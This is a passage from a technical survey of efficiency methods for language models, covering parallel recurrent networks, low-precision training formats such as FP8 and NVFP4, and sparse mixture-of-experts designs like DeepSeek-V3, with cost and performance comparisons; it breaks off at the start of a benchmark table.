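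Many newer models combine the two approaches. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model based on the transformer Olmo 3, but it uses Gated DeltaNet in place of the layers in which tokens attend only to nearby text. The model did better than Olmo 3 on standard evaluations. Mishra and colleagues added a nonlinear recurrent layer to such a hybrid and ran that layer one token at a time. A single layer improved accuracy and had little effect on training speed. They doubt that Newton's method is better, because diagonal matrices limit what a network can compute and nobody knows in advance how many repetitions a new design will need.

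Recurrent networks could probably, in principle, have scaled to large language models without the transformer, but they needed designs and GPU programs that researchers developed only years later. Linear recurrences offered one way to train in parallel. Another was to combine parallel scans with Newton's method. Both techniques existed long before 2017, but Danieli and colleagues first combined them for neural networks in 2023.

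### What parallel models give up

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same number of sequential steps whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. Some problems seem to need more steps as the input grows, such as finding the final order of five cups after a list of instructions for rearranging them. A recurrent network can store the current order in its state and update it after every instruction, but a transformer has to work out the final order in a single pass through its layers.

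In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal made this limit precise using circuits, networks of simple gates that each output yes or no. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path. They proved that constant-depth circuits can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one pass, if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The gates they used check whether enough of their inputs are "yes", and the class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to much higher precision than real models use.

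Most computer scientists believe that the cup problem and solving systems of linear equations both lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. *ParaTTT* (2026) notes that the limit on tracking rearrangements holds only if TC⁰ differs from a larger class called NC¹. The limit also applies only to long enough inputs, so a transformer may handle a short list of instructions. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

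Later work found that some parallel designs give up less than others. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026), Merrill, Jiang and colleagues estimated the circuit depth that different models need for inputs of 64,000 to 1 million tokens. The depth is proportional to about 16 to 20 for a transformer, at most about three times that for any linear recurrent network, and probably 256 to 400 for nonlinear recurrent networks in general. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a dissertation on Newton methods, arrives at the same rate of growth for nonlinear networks whose behaviour is predictable. ParaRNN needed less depth because three repetitions were enough at every length tested, but Danieli and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other networks.

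Merrill and colleagues also trained small models to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph, using graphs of up to 100 points for training and up to 300 for testing. All the models did well on graphs of the sizes they had trained on, but only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed close to perfect on the larger ones. In a second task, multiplying a long series of small matrices, the linear models DeltaNet and RWKV-7 also did well, while the transformer and Mamba did much worse. A linear recurrence with the right form of update can therefore compute more than a transformer, but Mamba's update is too simple.

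The proof by Merrill and Sabharwal covers a single pass and does not apply to a model that reads its own output. A transformer can write down the order of the cups after each instruction and use that text for the next one. Every token it writes adds another pass through the layers, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. Chain-of-thought models do this when they work through a problem in text before answering, though writing those tokens takes time.

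## Training with fewer bits per number

The transformer, published in 2017, let a GPU process every position in a text at once. The same year, researchers at Baidu and NVIDIA published a way to reduce the computing resources each operation needs by training networks mostly with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Some developers have since moved to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers.

Numbers with fewer bits take less time to fetch from memory, and chips can multiply more of them per second. They also take up less space, so developers can run bigger finished models on the same hardware. The saving helps much less with training bigger models, because the training program usually still keeps several 32-bit values for every parameter.

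### Floating-point formats

A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits called the exponent gives a power of two, and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, give the digits after the leading 1:

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^exponent

The number 6, for example, is 1.5 × 2². More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps. (The values closest to zero drop the leading 1, which extends the range a little.)

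| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest value above zero | Next value after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 1.008 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 1.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 1.25 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

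FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for the exponent, which gives it almost the range of FP32 and coarser steps than FP16. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

### Mixed-precision training

Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, used FP16 for most of the arithmetic and FP32 for the steps where rounding does lasting damage. One training step works like this:

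1. Copy the FP32 weights, known as master weights, into FP16.
2. Run the examples through the network, compute the loss, and multiply it by a constant such as 1,024.
3. Run backpropagation in FP16 to get the gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Every gradient comes out 1,024 times too large.
4. Convert the gradients to FP32, divide them by 1,024, and use them to update the master weights.

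The multiplication in step 2, called loss scaling, keeps small gradients from rounding to zero. The smallest FP16 number above zero is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ would be lost. Multiplying it by 1,024 first gives 1.024 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 stores as about 1.025 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing by 1,024 in FP32 then gives 1.001 × 10⁻⁸, an error of about 0.1%.

The FP32 master weights solve a different problem, which is that FP16 can round away small updates. Suppose a weight is exactly 1 and each update adds 0.0001. The next FP16 number after 1 is about 1.001, so the sum rounds back to 1. A thousand such updates should raise the weight to 1.1, but in FP16 it stays at 1. When Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech model without the FP32 copy, it lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms. With the copy, it matched the accuracy of FP32 training.

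Not every network needed loss scaling. Six image classifiers, including AlexNet, came within 0.3 percentage points of their FP32 accuracy without it. The object detector Multibox SSD failed to train without loss scaling, but with a scaling factor of only 8 it reached 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. A large LSTM language model needed a factor of 128.

Training programs can now adjust the scaling factor automatically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual procedure: if a gradient overflows, the program skips that update and lowers the factor, then raises it again after enough steps without an overflow. BF16 removes the need for scaling because its range is so wide (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). But the gaps between its numbers are about eight times as large as FP16's, so small updates are even more likely to be rounded away, and long training runs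 still need the FP32 master weights.

Narang and colleagues measured speedups of two to six times on individual operations limited by memory or arithmetic. They left the speed of whole training runs to future work.

### Memory per parameter

Most language models train with Adam, an update rule that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. The table lists how many bytes training stores for each parameter.

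| Stored value | FP32 training | Mixed precision with FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight used in the arithmetic | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| FP32 master weight | none | 4 |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

The two totals are the same, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes either way. That fills fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs before the model processes any tokens.

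Computing in fewer than 16 bits doesn't automatically reduce the memory needed per parameter. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a small language model whose supported matrix multiplications ran in 4-bit arithmetic for most of its training. Its developers stored the weights in BF16, but kept the master weights, both Adam averages and the accumulated gradients in FP32. Together these take 18 bytes per parameter, more than plain FP32 training needs.

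The memory savings come from activations, the layer outputs that the program stores during training because backpropagation needs them later. Halving their size can save a lot of memory when the batch is large. In the networks that Narang and colleagues trained, activations took up most of the memory, so total memory use fell by roughly half. A larger network could then fit on the same GPU, but programmers can also save this memory by processing fewer examples at a time or by recomputing activations when needed.

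Shorter numbers also reduce the time chips spend sending data to each other. In *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) isolated these effects from gains due to faster arithmetic, using NVIDIA's Hopper chips, which cannot do 4-bit arithmetic. They stored and sent activations in 4 bits but did the arithmetic at higher precision. On a model with 671 billion parameters, this cut peak activation memory by 11.8 gigabytes, or 14.8%, and raised training speed by 12.5% over an 8-bit baseline.

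### Eight bits in DeepSeek-V3

FP8 (E4M3) has only three mantissa bits, so rounding can change a number by about 6%. Training can tolerate this because each output of a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products, and random rounding errors partly cancel. Outliers are harder to deal with. A program has to scale its numbers to fit within the format's maximum of 448, and if one activation is far larger than the rest, a scale that fits it pushes the others towards zero.

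The Chinese company DeepSeek limited the effect of outliers in DeepSeek-V3, its large mixture-of-experts model of 2024, by using many scales instead of one. Each run of 128 activations had its own scale, and so did each block of 128 by 128 weights, so an outlier could reduce the precision of only the numbers in its own group.

Adding up the products caused a second problem. DeepSeek found that its H800 GPUs kept only about 14 bits of precision in the running total during FP8 multiplication. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was almost 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial total into FP32 after every 128 products.

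DeepSeek kept attention, normalization and the first and last layers in higher precision. It also stored the Adam optimizer's two averages in BF16 instead of FP32, which saves 4 bytes per parameter. It could have made this change without using 8-bit arithmetic.

The loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a BF16 run, a difference DeepSeek considered no more than the random variation between runs. DeepSeek tested this on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, not on DeepSeek-V3 itself.

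### Four bits

Outliers are much more damaging in FP4 because it can represent only eight magnitudes. Suppose 15 of 16 activations are close to 1 and the other is 100. To fit the largest under FP4's maximum of 6, the program divides them all by about 17. The other 15 become about 0.06, which rounds to 0 in FP4.

NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, limits the damage by giving every 16 numbers their own 8-bit scale, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. A second scale in FP32 covers the whole matrix. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) combines the format with four further measures:

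- About 15% of the layers, mostly near the end of the network, stay in higher precision. Training broke down when every layer used FP4.
- Before the multiplication that computes weight gradients, a Hadamard transform replaces each group of 16 numbers with 16 sums and differences of them. An outlier of 100 turns into sixteen contributions of about 25. Because both inputs go through the same transform, the product is unchanged apart from rounding.
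- Weights share scales in square blocks of 16 by 16, so they round to the same values in the forward and backward passes.
- Gradients round at random. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 with 80% probability and 3 with 20%, so the average is still 2.2.

Random rounding adds noise to each gradient, but the noise averages out over many tokens. Always rounding 2.2 down to 2 would push the weights slightly in the same direction at every step. In NVIDIA's tests, removing any one of the four measures increased the loss.

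NVIDIA used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and trained an FP8 version for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of training, but the gap widened to slightly above 1.5% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did slightly better on mathematics (86.9% against 86.2%) and worse on programming (56.7% against 59.5%), though NVIDIA suspects that noise in the programming tests explains part of that difference.

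Closing a small gap in loss can take many more training tokens. NVIDIA also trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three formats. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4, an older 4-bit format with coarser scaling. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to close the roughly one-point gap with NVFP4. If each point takes about that many extra tokens, NVFP4 would need over 50% more tokens to match BF16. Four-bit training would then have to run more than 1.5 times as fast to reach the same loss in the same time.

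Finishing training in higher precision is a less compute-intensive way to close much of the gap. *Dory1.0-4B* switched to BF16 after about 4.5 trillion of a planned 6 trillion tokens.

### The largest published 4-bit runs

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra appears to be the published training run with the most 4-bit computation. The model has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token, and NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, though this total includes some layers that stayed in higher precision.

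A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA instead copied the model at three points in the run, switched each copy to BF16, and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies'. This gap is smaller than in the 12-billion-parameter test, but the copies had done most of their training in 4 bits, so they may not show what BF16 would have achieved from the start. The run also became unstable at one point. Switching to BF16 did not fix the instability, so 4-bit rounding was probably not sustaining it.

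Inkling 2 Small, a model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is slightly larger in total but activates a smaller share of its parameters for each token. It has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, according to the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Only part of its training was in 4 bits. According to the company's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, the expert layers used NVFP4 in the forward pass. Because the backward pass is more sensitive to consistent rounding errors, it used an 8-bit format, MXFP8.

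### Peak speed and measured speed

NVIDIA's GB300 chip can do 15 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in NVFP4, three times its rate in MXFP8 and six times its rate in BF16. Whole training runs have sped up by much less:

- NVIDIA measured speedups of 1.31 to 1.73 times over FP8 on two Llama 3 models, with the largest gain on the 405-billion-parameter version.
- Thinking Machines Lab found that its recipe made pretraining 8% faster than MXFP8 throughout, and reinforcement learning 20% faster.
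- *Dory1.0-4B* reports a speedup of about 20% over BF16.

The gap arises because lower precision speeds up only some of the work. For Inkling 2 Small, the forward pass accounts for two of the six operations per parameter. If those two ran three times as fast and the six operations took up all the running time, the whole run would be only 1.29 times as fast. Dory1.0-4B gained 20% from arithmetic that is four to six times as fast, which implies that only about a fifth of the original running time went into the operations that sped up.

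The results do not necessarily conflict, because NVIDIA's highest figure comes from a very large model, where matrix multiplications probably take up more of the time. NVIDIA also sells these chips, so it has an interest in showing them at their best.

### Running a finished model in fewer bits

Running a trained model doesn't require gradients, master weights or running averages, so the 70-billion-parameter model that would fill fourteen GPUs in training can run on one with 4-bit weights. Fewer bits do let a bigger model fit when it is only being used. They also speed up text generation for a single user, because the chip has to read every active weight for each token and fewer bits mean less data to read.

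Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a model with 26.4 billion parameters, most of them in NVFP4, that takes up about 20 gigabytes. Company researchers ran the model on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory during a flight, with no internet connection, and it built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. At 16 bits, the weights alone would have taken 52.8 gigabytes, more than the laptop's memory could hold.

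The simplest way to produce a model with low-precision weights is to train it in higher precision and round the weights afterwards. Letting the model adapt to the rounding during training can often preserve more accuracy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes doing this late in training. The program keeps FP32 master weights but rounds the expert layers' weights to 4 bits before using them, so the model learns to work with the rounded values. When the model generates practice attempts for reinforcement learning, it uses the 4-bit weights directly, which reduces the computing resources needed.

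### How far precision can fall

Researchers who study how models scale often treat rounding as a loss of parameters. A common formula predicts loss from the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*E* is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Tanishq Kumar and colleagues replaced *N* with a smaller "effective" parameter count that depends on precision. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses the same idea for weights, multiplying *N* by a factor *f*(*P*) that rises towards 1 as the number of bits *P* increases. If the factor were 0.8 at 4 bits, a 10-billion-parameter model would do as well as an 8-billion-parameter model at full precision. Its weights would take up 5 gigabytes, compared with 16 for the smaller model at 16 bits. Lower precision can therefore be worthwhile even when it makes each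 parameter less useful.

The tradeoff gets worse as the number of bits falls. Kumar and colleagues estimated that training uses computation most efficiently at around 7 or 8 bits. They also found that rounding a finished model's numbers does more harm the more data the model has trained on, so extra training can eventually make the rounded model worse.

The later 4-bit runs have gone further than that estimate would suggest, but they don't refute the general idea. Kumar and colleagues tested models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's method uses finer scaling and leaves the most sensitive layers in higher precision. A better method changes how much a given number of bits degrades the model. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) notes that researchers have proposed different formulas for this effect and that most of what they know comes from experiments,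 not theory. Evidence on 4-bit methods is still limited. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several of them on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger runs.

The losses are harder to avoid below 4 bits. *pQuant* (2026) reports that two designs with weights of one or two bits performed clearly worse than a 16-bit model at 1.3 billion parameters. A third design nearly matched the 16-bit model, but did so by adding branches with 8-bit weights.

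Unlike the savings from faster chips or better training algorithms, the savings from using fewer bits have a fixed limit, even with perfect methods. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more remain before each weight is a single bit.

### More training, or a new ability?

In these training experiments, researchers found no task that only the low-precision model could do. They were unlikely to find one, because they counted a run as successful if it matched the higher-precision version. Any new ability would have to come from what developers did with the time they saved.

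That extra time has a fairly modest effect. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for transformers, 1.73 times as much compute reduces the part of the loss above the minimum by about 5%. If each of the three halvings from 32 bits to 4 had doubled the speed of a whole training run, the eightfold gain would reduce that part of the loss by about 18%. That could be enough to make a model useful for some task, but more chips or a longer run would have the same effect. If the speedups on Llama 3 are a fair guide, NVIDIA could probably have trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in FP8 with between 1.3 and 1.7 times as many chip-hours.

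The 48-gigabyte laptop is a clearer example of a threshold, because the 16-bit version of Inkling 2 Mini would not have fit in its memory. But a 64-gigabyte machine could have run that version and done the same tasks, so lower precision made an existing ability available on a cheaper computer.

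## Sparse mixture-of-experts: more parameters at the same cost per token

Low-precision training makes each operation faster, but an ordinary, or dense, model still uses every parameter for every token, so doubling its parameters doubles the arithmetic. A sparse mixture-of-experts model stores many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Its total number of parameters can therefore grow while the number of active parameters, the ones that process a given token, stays about the same.

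Unlike a faster kernel, which computes the same function as before, a mixture of experts is a different model. It is more efficient only if it reaches the same quality with less computation, so the size of the gain depends heavily on which dense model researchers compare it with.

### How the layer works

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, made up of a few large matrix multiplications, then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many and adds a small matrix called the router. In the version that Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, introduced, each token goes through these steps:

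1. The router multiplies the token's representation, x, by its matrix to get one score for each expert.
2. The program keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to one.
3. The k chosen experts each process the token.
4. The program multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results.

As a formula, with the sum running over the k chosen experts:

y = Σ p_i(x) · E_i(x)

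Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i and p_i(x) is its weight. Suppose the router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The top two experts get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73 · E₁(x) + 0.27 · E₂(x). The model doesn't run the other two experts for this token. With 400 experts, the router would compute more scores, but the amount of computation in the experts would be the same.

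Backpropagation trains the router together with the rest of the model, and nobody assigns subjects to the experts. If giving an expert more weight would have reduced the error, the update raises that expert's score for similar tokens.

### Keeping the load even

Without a correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, because an expert that does slightly better early on receives more tokens, improves faster and then receives even more. When Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts and no correction, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load. Adding a penalty for imbalance reduced that load to less than 1.5 times the average and lowered perplexity from 39.8 to about 35.6.

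Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used a simple form of the penalty:

penalty = α · N · Σ f_i · P_i

N is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts, N · Σ f_i · P_i equals 1 when the load is even and 4 when the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1. Fedus and colleagues set α to 0.01, which balanced the load without interfering much with learning to predict text.

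They also limited how many tokens an expert could accept. With 1,024 tokens and eight experts, an even share is 128 tokens each, and a limit 25% higher is 160. Tokens over the limit skip the expert and continue to the next layer unchanged. In their experiments, this typically happened to fewer than 1% of tokens.

A strong penalty can hurt quality by steering some tokens away from the most suitable expert. DeepSeek (2024) relied mainly on another method for DeepSeek-V3. The method adds an adjustable number to each expert's score when choosing experts, but not when weighting their outputs. After each training step, it lowers the number slightly for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. In an experiment with a 229-billion-parameter model, the method raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, from 68.3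 to 67.2. DeepSeek-V3 skipped no tokens during training.

### Moving tokens between machines

A large model's experts take up too much memory to copy onto every chip. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) therefore copied the attention layers onto every chip but divided the experts among the chips. Because a token's expert is often on a different chip, every mixture-of-experts layer has to send token representations to other chips and return the results.

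Sharing experts between chips also gives each expert a larger batch. If the router picks 4 of 256 experts for each token and a chip processes 1,024 tokens, each expert receives only about 16. That is too few to keep the arithmetic units busy while the chip reads the expert's weights. Pooling the tokens from 64 such chips gives each expert about 1,024.

Sending tokens between devices to reach their experts takes time. Fedus and colleagues found that, on the same hardware, a dense model processed 1,600 examples per second, while a sparse model doing the same amount of arithmetic per token processed 1,000.

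DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs in eight machines. It sent each token to at most four machines, because the links between machines carried less than a third as much data per second as the links inside them. Communication would still have taken about as long as the arithmetic, so DeepSeek scheduled the two to overlap, sending one group of tokens while the GPUs processed another.

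### From LSTMs to trillion-parameter transformers

Mixtures of experts date from 1991, but Shazeer and colleagues were the first to use them to make language models much larger. A few months before the transformer appeared, they put a mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers. Their model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity than models that did the same amount of arithmetic per word without the extra experts.

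Adding experts helped more when the models were trained on 100 billion words than on 10 billion. With 100 billion words, perplexity kept falling up to 65,536 experts, where it was 39% below that of a model that used the same amount of computation. The largest model, with twice as many experts and 137 billion parameters, did worse than the 65,536-expert model.

Lepikhin and colleagues applied the design to a transformer that translated 100 languages into English. Their 600-billion-parameter model took four days to train on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, or 22 core-years. Their best dense model had 2.3 billion parameters, took 235.5 core-years to train and translated less well.

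Both designs sent each token to more than one expert. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that the router could not learn without comparing at least two. Fedus and colleagues showed that one was enough, which reduced computation and communication between devices. Their Switch-Base model did as much computation per token as T5-Base, a dense Google model with 223 million parameters. With 64 experts, Switch-Base reached the same quality in one-seventh of the training time. They also trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

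### DeepSeek-V3's parameters and training cost

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three use experts. In each of those layers, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one shared expert processes every token. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

A token uses 9 of the 257 experts in each layer and all of the parameters outside the experts. Given the model's total and active parameter counts, the experts must hold about 657 billion parameters and the rest of the model about 14 billion. Each token therefore uses about 23 billion expert parameters plus the other 14 billion.

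DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

This main stage of training took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 NVIDIA H800s. The full training run took 2.79 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and test runs. Using 8-bit arithmetic also helped keep the cost low.

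A useful comparison for DeepSeek-V3 is the dense model that needs the least compute to match its performance, which would have far fewer than 671 billion parameters. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3 for the same tokens, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and almost 1,000 days of training at the same speed. But it would probably be the better model, because it would apply all of its parameters to every token, so the factor of 18 does not compare models of equal quality. Giving both models the same compute would be unfair to the dense one, which could then be trained on only 0.8 trillion tokens, or 1.2 per parameter, far below the 20 or so that developers often use as a guide.

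Sparsity reduces arithmetic but not memory. At 8 bits each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on one. For a single user, the chips read only the active parameters for each token. With many users, different tokens use different experts, so the chips read most of the model. Each of DeepSeek-V3's routed experts receives on average one token in 32, so keeping an H100 busy would take a batch of about 9,600 tokens, compared with around 300 for a dense model.

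Developers have kept using the design. The reports on two of the large models from 2026 whose 4-bit training was described earlier give these sizes:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% |
| Inkling 2 Small (2026) | 594 billion | 17 billion | 2.9% |

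DeepSeek-V4, also from 2026, uses expert layers too.

### Why estimates range from 2 to 11

Gundlach and colleagues put the training gain from mixture-of-experts models at a factor of at most 2, a figure they took from earlier studies because the gain is hard to measure at the small scale of their own experiments. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a factor of about 7 from the Switch results, and about 11 from comparing the GPU-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B.

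Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of dense model:

| Sparse model | Dense model | Gain | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-Base | T5-Base, same arithmetic per token | 7 | Training time |
| Switch-Base | T5-Large, 3.5 times the arithmetic per token | 2.5 | Training time |
| Switch-C, 1.6 trillion parameters | T5-XXL, 7 times the arithmetic per token | 4 | Training time |
| DeepSeekMoE, 16 billion parameters | Llama 2 7B | 2.5 | Compute |
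| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | 11 | GPU-hours |

The first two rows describe the same sparse design. A developer who wanted better quality than the small T5-Base could have trained T5-Large instead. Compared with T5-Large, the gain falls from 7 to 2.5. Fedus and colleagues measured this gain in hours. Measured in operations, it would be more than 3.5, because Switch-Base did less arithmetic per token and needed fewer tokens. The gain in hours is smaller because routing and communication used up part of the saving.

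The factor of 11 is the weakest evidence for the benefit of sparsity itself. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the two models used different GPUs and that DeepSeek-V3 had other algorithmic improvements. The companies also trained them on different data.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang et al., 2025) made a stricter comparison, between sparse and dense models with the same total number of parameters and the same training compute. With 2 billion parameters, a sparse model that used 20% of them per token beat the dense model and came close to a dense model trained with almost twice the compute. With 7 billion parameters, the sparse model had a higher average score in every test category than a dense model trained with almost twice the compute. Many of the scores were low, though. On MMLU, a four-choice test where random guessing would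 get about 25%, the sparse model got 33% and the dense one 31%.

The sparse models needed more text to achieve this. Because each token took less arithmetic, the same compute covered 4.6 times as many tokens in the 2-billion-parameter experiment. Li and colleagues then limited both kinds of model to the same text and trained the sparse ones on it several times. The sparse models still predicted text better than the dense ones, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell to 25%, no better than guessing. A developer with plenty of chips but little new text would therefore gain less from sparsity.

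A gain of 2 to 4 times over a good dense model seems the most reasonable estimate. It is unclear whether the gain grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as constant, while Sanderson and colleagues argue that it is greatest in very large models.

This choice of baseline also affects estimates of how fast algorithms improve. If sparse models are always twice as efficient as dense transformers, a series of ever larger sparse models shows no further improvement over dense transformers. Compared with LSTMs, the same series appears to improve by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

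### How sparse a model should be

Researchers have extended the usual formula for loss to include sparsity. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses a version based on *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025):

loss = a / N^α + b / D^β + c / (1 − S)^λ + j / ((1 − S)^δ · N^γ) + e

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, with N counting all the experts. S measures how much of the model goes unused for each token. The third term depends only on sparsity, while the fourth lets the effect of sparsity vary with model size. The other letters are constants fitted to training runs.

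According to the fitted formula, greater sparsity lowers the best achievable loss at every compute budget examined. As sparsity increases, the best model at a given budget has more total parameters but fewer active ones. These results account only for the model's arithmetic. Memory and communication also limit what a real cluster can run, so the best choice in practice can differ.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, using about 20% of the parameters per token worked best for models with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters. *Parameters vs FLOPs* had instead found that the best level of sparsity depends on model size, but Li and colleagues suspect that its models had too little training.

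The two approaches also impose different limits. Li and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, as a developer with limited memory would have to, so making a model sparser only reduces its active parameters. The 2026 formula lets the total grow, so a sparser model can make up for using a smaller share of its parameters by having more in total. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 5.5% of its parameters per token, well below Li and colleagues' best value, but DeepSeek had enough GPUs to hold a very large model.

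### Knowledge and reasoning

Sparsity adds parameters without adding arithmetic per token, so it might help more with remembering facts than with working through problems. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri et al., 2024) tested this idea with proofs and experiments.

The proofs cover only single-layer transformers. Suppose a model has to memorize arbitrary labels for *n* random inputs. A dense model needs roughly *n* parameters, all of them active. A sparse model can divide the inputs among its experts, so each expert memorizes only a fraction of them. If each token's representation has *m* numbers, roughly √(*nm*) active parameters are enough. For a million inputs and *m* = 100, that is on the order of 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, although the sparse model still needs about a million in total.

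The reasoning problem was to decide whether a two-step path connects two points in a graph. Attention must compress the relevant information into one representation before any expert receives it. If that representation is too small, adding experts can't recover what was lost. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a mixture-of-experts model below a certain width can't solve the problem however many experts it has, while a somewhat wider dense model can. The proof doesn't cover models with many layers or models that write out intermediate steps.

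The paper's experiments followed the same pattern. Sparse models matched dense models with the same total parameters at memorizing a large phone book, while using much less computation. Adding experts did not help models find the shortest path through a graph, but making a dense model wider did.

Jelassi and colleagues also trained sparse and dense models on 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text. The sparse models did about as well as dense models with the same total parameters on questions about world knowledge, but worse on common sense and mathematics. Adding experts while keeping the active parameters fixed continued to improve memorization, but the gains in reasoning levelled off.

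Fedus and colleagues had already seen signs of this. Switch-Base answered 30.7% of TriviaQA's factual questions correctly without looking anything up, compared with 24.5% for T5-Base. On the harder set of ARC, a test of science questions that require reasoning, it scored lower than T5-Base, 32.8% against 35.5%. But the pattern was not consistent, since Switch-Base did much better on Winogrande, a test of common sense, with 73.3% against 66.6%.

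Comparing two of the largest Switch models suggests that arithmetic per token matters separately from the number of parameters. Switch-C had four times as many parameters as Switch-XXL but did about a seventh of the arithmetic per token. The two predicted text about equally well, but after further training on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, Switch-C answered 87.7% of questions correctly and Switch-XXL 89.6%.

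The disadvantage in reasoning may depend on how sparse the model is. Li and colleagues' models with 20% of their parameters active beat dense models in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Sparser versions remained well behind in mathematics even after further training on example answers.

### A dense model with similar abilities

Llama 3.1 405B shows that sparsity was not the only way to reach DeepSeek-V3's general level of ability. It uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek tested both models before any training to follow instructions:

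| Test | Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
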